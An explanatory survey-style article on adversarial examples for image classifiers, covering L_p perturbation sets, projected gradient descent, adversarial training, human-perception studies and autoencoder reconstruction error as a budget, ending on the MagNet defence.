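# Reconstruction error and autoencoders as limits on adversarial attacks

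## Adversarial examples, perturbation sets and autoencoders

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Most of the research concerns pictures. In a typical case from *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an image network labels a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence, but gives a wrong label after each pixel is changed by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, too little for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They produced such images for every network they studied and every picture they sampled, and got AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, to label a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

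An adversarial attack needs a rule for which changes to an input are allowed. The usual rule limits the size of the change in pixel values. This is easy to compute but matches human perception poorly, so some researchers have looked for rules that take account of what the data look like. Some of these rules use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress inputs of a particular kind and then rebuild them. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits rebuilds digits well and most other images poorly, so its reconstruction error is a rough measure of whether an altered image still looks like a digit.

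### Attacks and perturbation sets

Write f for the model, x for an input that f handles correctly, y for the correct label and x' for the altered input. The loss ℓ(f(x'), y) is a number that grows as the model's answer on x' moves away from y. For a classifier, which assigns each input one label from a fixed list, the usual choice is cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, write the attack as a search for the altered input with the highest loss:

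$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)$$

The perturbation set S(x) contains every altered input that the attacker may use in place of x.

Without S(x), the attacker's problem is trivial. If x is a handwritten 3, an attacker free to choose any image can submit a clear picture of a 7. The classifier answers "7", which gives a very high loss against the label 3 even though the answer is correct. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) excludes changes large enough to alter what an image means, and states the assumption behind the usual restriction, which is that small changes do not alter the true class. When that assumption fails, S(x) contains images whose correct label is no longer y. The attack will find them, and the experimenter will count correct answers as errors. S(x) can also be too narrow. If it leaves out changes that would not affect a person's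 answer, the model will look safer than it is.

Limiting the size of a perturbation is only a proxy for preserving the input's true class, and some tasks don't need the limit. Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection, the altered program must still behave as malware while evading the detector, but it may not matter how much of the file the attacker rewrites.

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the perturbation set S(x) specifies the capabilities. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label or, in a targeted attack, a particular wrong label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and may only be able to send it inputs and read the answers. Researchers usually define S(x) by capping some quantity,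 called the budget, such as a distance or a reconstruction error.

### L_p balls

The standard budget is an L_p norm of the difference between x' and x. Capping it at ε gives the L_p ball:

$$S(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the distance measures in common use. L0 is the number of pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

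These norms can assign very different sizes to the same change in an image. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, scaled here from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in L0, L2 and L∞. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a change of size 784 in L0, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. An L∞ ball with ε = 0.1 therefore includes the brightened image but not the one with a single changed pixel. The opposite is true of an L2 ball with ε = 1.

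Carlini and Wagner warn that no distance metric measures human perceptual similarity perfectly. Even so, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of a network that assesses medical scans, still gives L2 and L∞ as the common choices. Part of their appeal is that they allow claims precise enough to refute. If the designers of a defence claim that it resists changes of L2 length up to 1.5, an attacker who succeeds within that limit has broken it. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attacker who succeeds under some other limit has learned something useful but has not broken the defence.

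### One step of projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search a perturbation set. The attacker starts at x, or at a random point of S(x), and repeats this update, here in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use for L∞ balls:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x' + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'}\, \ell(f(x'), y))\big)$$

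The gradient ∇ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and α is the step size. Every pixel therefore moves by α in whichever direction raises the loss. That may carry x' out of S(x), and the projection Π moves it back to the nearest point of the set. (The method climbs the loss, so "descent" sounds wrong; it is descent on the loss with its sign reversed.)

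For an L∞ ball the projection is simple clipping. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, give the formula, which for pixels between 0 and 1 becomes

$$x'_i \leftarrow \min\{1,\; x_i + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \varepsilon,\; v_i\}\}$$

where v_i is the value of pixel i just after the step. Let ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, and follow a pixel that starts at 0.50 and whose brightening always raises the loss. The first step takes it to 0.54 and the next to 0.58. A third step would take it to 0.62, which is more than 0.10 from where it began, so clipping returns it to 0.60, and there it stays unless the gradient changes sign. A black background pixel that the gradient pushes downward goes to −0.04, and clipping returns it to 0.

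An L∞ ball is a box, so the limit on each pixel does not depend on the other pixels, and clipping each one separately gives the nearest allowed image. An L2 ball is nearly as convenient, because the attacker can shrink the difference x' − x to length ε whenever it is longer, although the limits on pixel values need separate handling. There is generally no such simple way to find the nearest allowed image when the boundary of the set depends on a neural network.

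PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in S(x). Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting it from 100,000 random points in the L∞ ball around each of several MNIST and CIFAR10 images (CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at many different images, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The experiment covered only L∞ balls, and the losses may not cluster as tightly for a perturbation set of another shape.

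### Adversarial training

The same search can serve as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it on the results. Mądry and colleagues express this as a min-max problem, with θ for the model's parameters and 𝔼 for the average over the data:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, in practice a run of PGD on each training input. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10 against the strongest attacks in their tests. The objective has changed little since, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives it as the standard starting point for work on language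 models.

S(x) is part of the formula, so the developer has to choose it before training begins. The training objective doesn't require the model to resist alterations outside S(x), so a poor choice can leave the model vulnerable as well as make its test score misleading. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set to capture perceptual similarity. They used the L∞ ball and described better notions of similarity as an important direction for research.

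### Autoencoders and the data manifold

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder E compresses an input x into a short list of numbers z = E(x), its latent code, and the decoder D turns the code back into an input. The space of possible codes is the latent space. The distance between an input and its rebuilt version is the reconstruction error:

$$e(x) = \|x - D(E(x))\|$$

Training adjusts both parts together to minimize the average squared error over the data. Each input is its own target, so no labels are needed.

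A code of ten numbers cannot record 784 arbitrary pixel values, so an autoencoder that compresses MNIST digits to ten numbers can rebuild them accurately only by exploiting what digits have in common. A 28 × 28 grid filled with random values looks like static and practically never like a digit. A person writing a 3 mainly varies the slant, the thickness of the stroke and the size of the loops. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) collects estimates of how many independent directions of variation MNIST has. One estimate is between 7 and 13, and one autoencoder rebuilt the digits accurately from codes of only five numbers.

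Researchers say that the data lie on or near a manifold, a thin and usually curved region of input space with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving along the manifold of handwritten digits makes a 3 lean further or thickens its stroke, while moving off it adds speckle that no pen would leave. Nobody has a formula for this manifold, but a trained autoencoder approximates it. *Context-dependent manifold learning* (2026) defines the learned manifold as the set of all reconstructions the autoencoder can produce. Since the reconstruction D(E(x)) always lies on the learned manifold, a small reconstruction error e(x) means that x is close to it.

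An on-manifold adversarial example is one that lies on the data manifold or a learned approximation of it, but moving along the manifold can change the true label. For example, a handwritten 5 can turn gradually into a 6 while remaining plausible handwriting at every step. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) therefore requires that the model misclassify x' while y remains the most probable label for x' under the true data distribution. Nobody can check this condition exactly, because the true distribution is unknown. Attackers use stand-ins, most commonly keeping x' close to x in some sense.

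Many of these methods rely on a variational autoencoder (VAE). An ordinary autoencoder learns nothing about codes that no training input produced, so a point between the codes of two good digits may decode to a smear. The encoder of a VAE returns a small cloud of codes for each input, a probability distribution q(z|x) with a mean and a spread in every latent coordinate. Training draws a code from the cloud, decodes it and maximises

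$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the input x given the code z. The prior p(z) is a simple fixed distribution, usually a standard normal, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. As *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, the two terms compete. With a Gaussian decoder, log p(x|z) is the negative squared reconstruction error, up to a scale and a constant, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL term penalises clouds that stray from the prior and keeps them from shrinking to single points. The decoder therefore has to cope with noisy codes, and the clouds together have to cover the region where the prior is concentrated. Ideally, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), every code drawn from the prior then decodes to a valid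 sample. An attacker can therefore reasonably look for altered digits among the codes near E(x), which now denotes the centre of the cloud.

### Perturbation sets from autoencoders

An autoencoder can define S(x) in three ways:

1. $S(x) = \{x' : e(x') \le \tau \ \text{and}\ \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$. The attacker alters the input directly, keeping its reconstruction error under a threshold τ and obeying a closeness constraint that ties it to x; Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, combined these ingredients on handwritten digits, though as penalties to trade off and not as hard caps.
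2. $S(x) = \{D(z) : \|z - E(x)\| \le \eta\}$. The attacker encodes x, moves the code by at most η and decodes the result, as Stutz and colleagues did.
3. $S(x) = \{g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \eta\}$. A generator g decodes a latent code jointly with x, so that the code describes an alteration (a change of lighting, say) and not a whole image; Wong and Kolter trained such generators on pairs of original and altered inputs.

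The cap on e(x') needs its closeness constraint. Without that constraint, the attacker could again replace the 3 with a neatly written 7, which also has a low reconstruction error. In the sets that η defines, the latent radius enforces closeness, and the attacker can run PGD on the code z, where projection is as easy as for an L_p ball.

The symbol ε caps the distance between x' and x in input space, τ caps the distance between x' and its own reconstruction, and η caps a distance in latent space. Papers use different letters for these limits (Wong and Kolter write ε for the latent radius), and the same value can allow different amounts of change in different spaces. Stutz and colleagues set both ε and η to 0.3. In image space, that lets every pixel move almost a third of the way from black to white. In the latent space of their digit model, where each code has ten coordinates between −2 and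 2, it lets each coordinate move by 0.3, and the decoder determines how much the image changes.

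## Why distance in pixels is a poor guide to what people see

Researchers use an L_p ball of radius ε around an image x as a stand-in for the altered images that a person would still take for x. The ball can leave out images that look like x and include images that do not. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes this using two conditions. A small distance is *necessary* for similarity if every image that looks like x lies within ε of x, and *sufficient* if every image within ε of x looks like x.

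Two images can be far apart in pixels and still look the same to people, so testing a model only on the ball of images within a small pixel distance of the original is too narrow. The ball can also contain images that show something else, and adversarial training then teaches the model to give those images labels that people would reject.

One image can look like another in a strict or a loose sense. In the strict sense, a person cannot tell the two apart. In the loose sense, the person may see a difference but gives both images the same label, as with a photograph of a horse and the same photograph turned by 20 degrees. An adversarial example only has to look like the original in the loose sense, because only the correct label has to stay the same. Researchers who call their changes imperceptible are claiming that the images look alike in the strict sense.

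### Similar images outside the ball

A CIFAR10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual L∞ radius for these photographs is 8/255, or 8 brightness levels. The points of that ball farthest from x, measured in L2, are its corners, where every value has moved by the full 8 levels:

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

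Slightly rotating or shifting the same photograph moves it much farther in pixel distance. Sharif and colleagues measured two such images, a dog that a classifier mistook for a cat and a horse that it mistook for a truck. Each image's L2 distance from its original was at least 15.83, about nine times that of the corner. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87.

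The distances are so large because an L_p norm compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position. If a handwritten 1 is a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background, moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. A person still sees the same 1, but the change has size 40 in L0, 6.3 in L2 and 1 in L∞, the maximum possible for L∞.

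Enlarging the ball to include such images doesn't help. Every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an L∞ ball of radius 0.87 around any photograph also contains a plain grey square.

The two images come from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, in which Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker choose only an angle of up to 30 degrees and a horizontal and a vertical shift of up to about 10% of the image's size (3 pixels on CIFAR10). They tried 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image, and counted the model as fooled if any of them produced a wrong label. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs. The attacker needs only the model's answers, not its gradients. Adversarial training on an L∞ ball did not make models robust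 to rotations and shifts, and combining these with small pixel changes lowered accuracy further.

Engstrom and colleagues also tried a gradient-based search, running 200 steps of PGD on the angle and the two shifts, but it missed many of the wrong answers that the plain search found. The loss has many peaks of very different heights as the angle and shifts vary, whereas Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD runs inside an L∞ ball all end at about the same loss. So a perturbation set with few parameters can be harder for PGD to search than a ball with thousands of dimensions.

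Engstrom and colleagues partly protected models against these attacks by training them on the worst of ten random transformations of each image and, at test time, taking a vote of the model's predictions over several random transformations of its input. Their best ImageNet model kept 56% accuracy against the strongest attack, compared with 34% for a model trained on random rotations and shifts alone.

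People can easily see a 30-degree rotation, so these attacks show only that images can be similar in the loose sense even when the distance between them is large. Testing similarity in the strict sense requires a different experiment, in which people report when they first notice a change.

### Different images inside the ball

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States and asked each to label 25 small images, choosing from ten labels. They ran a separate study for each norm, with MNIST digits for L0 and CIFAR10 photographs for L2 and L∞. Each participant saw only one kind of image: unaltered images, ordinary adversarial examples, or images about as close to the originals but designed to mislead people as well as the network. The attacks targeted the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues.

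For the L0 study, a member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784, slightly less than the ordinary attack's 4.90%. For the other norms, a program made both the ordinary and the misleading examples at the same distance from the originals. It steered the ordinary ones towards a high score for structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and the misleading ones towards a low score.

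| How often people gave the correct label | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the L2 study, the ordinary and the misleading images were the same distance from their originals, yet people's accuracy differed by 32 percentage points. The direction of the change mattered, which a norm does not measure. On a confidence scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the misleading digits were almost as sure of their wrong answers (4.19) as others were of their right ones (4.47), so the edits had produced convincing new digits. For the misleading photographs, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many people could not tell what they were seeing and guessed.

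Both radii used for the photographs are larger than those now usual on CIFAR10. An L∞ change of 0.1 is 25.5 brightness levels, more than three times the standard 8, and an L2 distance of 6 is more than three times the distance to the farthest corner of the standard L∞ ball. The L0 result has a different weakness, because a person edited those digits by hand. The edited digits show that the L0 ball contains misleading images, but not that an attack program would find them. Sharif and colleagues note that people may be impossible to fool at smaller thresholds, though some attacks on the network would then fail too.

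### Changes that alter the true label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made an attack out of images like these. An ordinary adversarial example changes only the model's answer. An *invariance-based* adversarial example changes only the right answer. With O(x) for the label that people would give to x, the attacker starts from an input that the model handles correctly and looks for an x' with

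$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad O(x') \neq O(x), \qquad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

where x' must still be recognisable as something. In one of their examples, a change to 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, and a model trained to ignore such small changes goes on answering "3".

Their program takes a digit, finds the closest training digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and copies over the difference. For L0 attacks it copies only part of the difference. They also made 50 examples by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an example counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. Within an L∞ radius of 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used to train their MNIST network, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and hand editing on 26%. Within a radius of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. At 0.4 an attacker can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new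 one on the black background at 0.4, so the two strokes are nearly equally bright.

One of the networks they tested came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the MNIST test digits, no change within 0.4 could move its answer away from the original label. It agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade examples and on 63% of the 100 automatic examples, most of which had kept their original label. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the network's answer stays the same within that distance, and the images within that distance include other digits.

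Robust training made this problem worse. On the successful examples at radius 0.3, an undefended network gave the new human label 33% of the time, and the network of Mądry and colleagues never did. These percentages rest on few images, but every robust model agreed with people less often than the undefended one did, and agreement fell as the ε used in training increased. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained strongly robust models.

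Choosing a better ε does not solve the problem. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest image with a different true label. A shifted copy of x has the same label but can easily be farther away than ε*. If it is, a radius below ε* excludes the copy, and the model may misclassify it. A radius large enough to include the copy also includes the image with the different label, so a model that is constant over the ball misclassifies that image. Avoiding both errors requires a distance measure that places every image with x's label closer to x than any image with another label.

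Suppose a distance always placed an image closer to images of its own class than to images of other classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With it, one could take one correctly labelled image of each class and give any new image the label of the closest one, which would always be right. The result holds for any distance, including one computed by a neural network. It rules out a perfect distance, but not one that makes fewer mistakes than an L_p norm.

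### Human labels at the standard radius

The radii in these experiments were large, so sufficiency might still hold at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using the most robust CIFAR10 model of its time, which they had trained. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, the model labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images, 28% of the model's apparent errors, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong label, because the attack had drawn a recognisable object of another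 class. The rest of the invalid images showed no clear object.

If people would have correctly labelled every attacked image that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, so a model that matched people perfectly would still seem to fail on about one attacked image in ten. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that models would also level off near 90%, however much computing power went into them.

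The human evidence here is thin, since all three raters belonged to the research team. The count of invalid images also depends on the model under attack. Attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that mean something to people, while attacks on ordinary networks tend to produce what looks like faint noise. The figure of 727 therefore reflects what the attack finds against one very robust model, and is weak evidence of how common such images are in the ball. But it suggests that the standard benchmark becomes less accurate as models improve, because more of the remaining "errors" are images whose label has changed.

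*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) informally reports the same effect. Fort showed a lecture audience two images altered by no more than 8/255 and a short list of possible labels. Most of the audience called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the model had. Two selected images and a restricted choice of answers show only that such cases exist.

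### When people notice a change

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested the strict sense of similarity in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*. They altered photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels, in ten ways. Eight of the alterations were simple patterns, ranging from a change to a single red value to a change to every value in the image. The other two were directions found by attacks on an image network, one of them PGD. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the alteration step by step and stopped when the picture became just noticeably different from the original. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

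If a distance d matches perception, the just-noticeable image should lie equally far from the original in every direction. Write v for a direction and a_v for the strength at which people start to notice it. The study then measures the mismatch by the ratio

$$\kappa = \frac{\max_v d(x + a_v v,\, x)}{\min_v d(x + a_v v,\, x)}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. It came out far above 1 for every distance that Sen and colleagues tried. The table gives the range over the three photographs, calculated from the median participant and leaving out trials in which people gave up without noticing anything.

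| Distance | κ |
|---|---|
| L1 (sum of all changes) | 46,460 to 499,559 |
| L2 | 90 to 143 |
| L3 | 11 to 18 |
| L∞ | about 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 42,919 to 68,457 |
| 1 minus structural similarity | 11,786 to 56,933 |
| Distance between network embeddings | 355 to 854 |

Earth mover's distance, distance between embeddings, and structural similarity all did worse than L∞, although people had proposed them as closer to perception or meaning. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's. The embeddings are the 2,048 numbers in the last hidden layer of an image classifier.

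The ranking partly reflects the scale of each measure, because squaring a distance squares κ but leaves the shapes of the balls unchanged. Structural similarity is probably affected, since it responds to small changes roughly as a squared error does. Its square root would still give ratios of about 109 to 239, well above those for L∞. With three photographs and ten directions, the study supports the claim that all these distances fit badly, but it is weaker evidence about which fits best.

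Together, two of the cases show both failures at the usual limit of 8 levels. In the cat photograph, participants did not notice a small altered rectangle until its values had changed by 35 levels, but the classifier labeled the photograph "lynx" from 20 levels on. The ball therefore excludes the unnoticed attacks between 20 and 35 levels. In the panda photograph, participants noticed a change of 4 levels along one of the attack directions, so the ball includes changes that people can see.

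Newer studies disagree about how often people notice changes at the standard radius. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. People did poorly at 1 and 2 levels, but recognised most altered images at 4 and over 80% at 8. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on models that take both images and text, participants flagged only 27.4% of the attacked images at 8 levels and 42% at 16.

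The designs differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Redgrave and Czajka began with worked examples and showed each participant the clean version of every photograph among the altered ones, so participants could compare the two. The attacks also differed, and the choice of attack alone can greatly affect how visible the changes are. In a further test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ten participants picked the 20 most altered-looking images out of 40. The set had ten images from each of four attacks, all with the same L∞ budget of 16 levels. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% of those from each of the two least visible.

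### The case for L_p balls

Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used L_p norms, half of those because earlier papers had. Following earlier papers is a poor reason to use these norms, but there are better ones.

An L_p limit is exact, and anyone can check it without a trained model. Fort describes a case where such a check exposed a mistake. Other researchers had reported an attack that cut accuracy to almost zero on a defence Fort had helped design. Their program ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but it measured that change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total could reach 160/255. Fort measured the total change and found about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. The researchers agreed that they had made a mistake. If the limit had depended on a trained network, the two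 groups would first have had to agree on which network to use.

L_p balls also allow proofs. An L∞ ball gives every pixel an interval, and a program can compute the resulting intervals at each layer of a network in turn. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score of the correct label at the last layer exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, the network labels every image in the ball correctly. The intervals are often too wide to prove this, but when they succeed, the guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Together with the easily computed projection that makes PGD fast, these proofs explain why researchers could compare hundreds of attacks and defences on the same terms.

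Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend the L_p ball on these grounds. They say that resistance within it is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since a model that withstands tiny changes may still fail under others, such as a rotation. They contrast this with research on language models, where attackers may usually submit any text and where, in their view, it has become hard to tell whether defences are improving. They write that even the simple L_p problem remains largely unsolved.

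This defence still depends on every image in the ball keeping its true label, even if the ball doesn't match perception. Tramèr and colleagues show that this assumption fails for MNIST at 0.3 and 0.4, and results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that it fails for some CIFAR10 images at 8/255. A smaller radius makes the assumption safer but also means that the test covers less.

### Attackers who need no original

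All of this assumes that the attacker starts from a given image and has to stay near it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that many real attackers face no such constraint. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold anything up to the camera. A spammer can write any message that conveys the advertisement. Someone who streams a pirated sports broadcast does start from a given video and must keep it watchable, but viewers will tolerate obvious distortion. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is easier than designing a subtle pattern of stickers. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic attacker who must start from a particular input and may make only undetectable changes, and they found no convincing case.

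Their argument is much stronger against L_p balls as a description of attackers than against them as a test of models, which is the use Rando and colleagues defend. If an invisible change makes a classifier mislabel a robin, that fault is worth studying whether or not an attacker would exploit it.

Some attackers have to avoid suspicion, for example when they play a sound that a voice assistant obeys and people nearby take for ordinary noise. The input then has to pass as normal but need not resemble any particular original. A cap on reconstruction error without a closeness constraint is one way to express this requirement. But without an original there is no label to carry over, so someone has to judge what each input shows, and the experimenter can no longer score millions of attacks automatically.

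## Reconstruction error as the attacker's budget

A cap on reconstruction error works as a perturbation set only if e(x) is small for realistic inputs and grows as inputs become less realistic. Training an autoencoder minimises e(x) on real data, which meets the first requirement. It is less obvious that the second is met, because ordinary training never uses unrealistic inputs.

Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, describe two opposing pressures on an autoencoder. To reconstruct digits accurately, it must record how real digits differ from one another, but a short code or another training constraint forces it to drop everything else. If someone adds a speck to a picture of a 3, the code has no room for the speck, so the autoencoder rebuilds the 3 without it, and the missing speck adds to the reconstruction error e(x).

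### Reconstruction error and the density of the data

Alain and Bengio made this precise for the *denoising* autoencoder, which receives an input with random noise added and has to return the clean version. Let the noise n be Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and let p be the probability density of the data. Under squared error, the best output for an input x is the average of all the clean inputs x − n that could have produced it, each weighted by its density:

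$$D(E(x)) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_n[\,p(x-n)\,(x-n)\,]}{\mathbb{E}_n[\,p(x-n)\,]}$$

If the data are denser on one side of x, the clean inputs on that side carry more weight and the average shifts towards them. For small σ, the shift is approximately

$$D(E(x)) - x \approx \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(x)$$

The gradient of log p points in the direction in which the density p rises fastest, so the autoencoder moves an input x towards more typical data. The reconstruction error is the length of that move, which is about σ² times the length of the gradient at x.

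Suppose the data scatter around a straight line with standard deviation s and are spread evenly along it. At a distance t from the line, log p has fallen by t²/(2s²), so its gradient has length t/s² and

$$e(x) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\, t$$

The reconstruction error is then proportional to the distance from the line. For this simple density, the factor is exactly σ²/(s² + σ²) for any σ. With s = 0.05 and σ = 0.01, an input 0.1 from the line has an error of about 0.004, and an input 0.2 away has twice that. When the noise is much wider than the scatter of the data, the factor is close to 1, so the autoencoder moves every input almost all the way back to the line and e(x) is nearly equal to the distance.

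The approximation assumes Gaussian noise, squared error, a σ that shrinks towards zero and a nonzero density at x. It also assumes an autoencoder with unlimited capacity, unlimited data and perfect training. No real autoencoder meets all these conditions, so Alain and Bengio also trained a network on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, with σ = 0.01. The shifts D(E(x)) − x pointed towards the spiral and were close to zero on it. But they trained the network several times and showed the two most visually appealing results, so the experiment illustrates the theory without showing how reliably it holds. They expect other regularised autoencoders to behave similarly, but they argue for this by intuition, without a proof.

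The error can also be near zero far from the data, for example halfway between two arms of the spiral, because it reflects steepness rather than distance. In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) add that the approximation may fail far from the data, because training rarely visits those regions. They therefore treat reconstruction error as a practical heuristic. In one test, they attached a denoising autoencoder to the hidden layer of a small text-generating network. The autoencoder's error rose steadily as the network wrote without guidance, which is consistent with the network drifting away from its training text.

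### An example with data on a diagonal

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between the two kinds of budget. The data lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the autoencoder maps every point to the nearest point on that line. The reconstruction error of a point (a, b) is therefore its distance from the line, |a − b|/√2. The attacker starts from x = (0.5, 0.5).

| Altered input | Distance from x | Reconstruction error | L2 ball, ε = 0.2 | Cap, τ = 0.05 |
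|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.14 | 0.14 | allowed | excluded |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.57 | 0 | excluded | allowed |
| (0.62, 0.58) | 0.14 | 0.03 | allowed | allowed |

The ball allows the point (0.6, 0.4), which is near x but doesn't look like a real input, while the cap rejects it. The reverse is true of (0.9, 0.9), a realistic input that has little to do with x.

Suppose the true label changes from A to B at (0.7, 0.7). With the cap alone, the experimenter would count a correct answer of "B" at (0.9, 0.9) as a successful attack on x, so the cap needs a closeness constraint.

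Together, the two limits confine the attacker to a strip about 0.4 long and 0.1 wide, which covers 31% of the ball's area. The label changes 0.28 from x, beyond the end of the strip. If it changed at (0.6, 0.6) instead, only 0.14 from x, the strip would contain inputs whose true label is B. The cap on e prevents most movement across the line but allows movement along it, which can change the true label, so the cap can't make up for a closeness constraint that is too loose.

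### MagNet and its defeat

Reconstruction error was first used in this field as a defence. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) assumed that adversarial examples usually lie off the data manifold, and they protected a classifier with a detector and a reformer. The detector computes the reconstruction error e(x) and rejects the input if the error exceeds a threshold. The reformer replaces each remaining input with its reconstruction D(E(x)) before classification. The detector should catch large alterations, and the reformer should remove small ones. Neither needs adversarial examples for training.

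For MNIST, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector wrongly rejected at most 0.1% of ordinary validation digits. They counted a decision as correct if MagNet either rejected an altered image or labelled it correctly. By that measure, MagNet scored over 99% against nine of ten attacks and 92% against the tenth. For CIFAR-10, they added detectors that compare the classifier's output on an image with its output on the reconstruction, and MagNet scored over 75% against all ten attacks.

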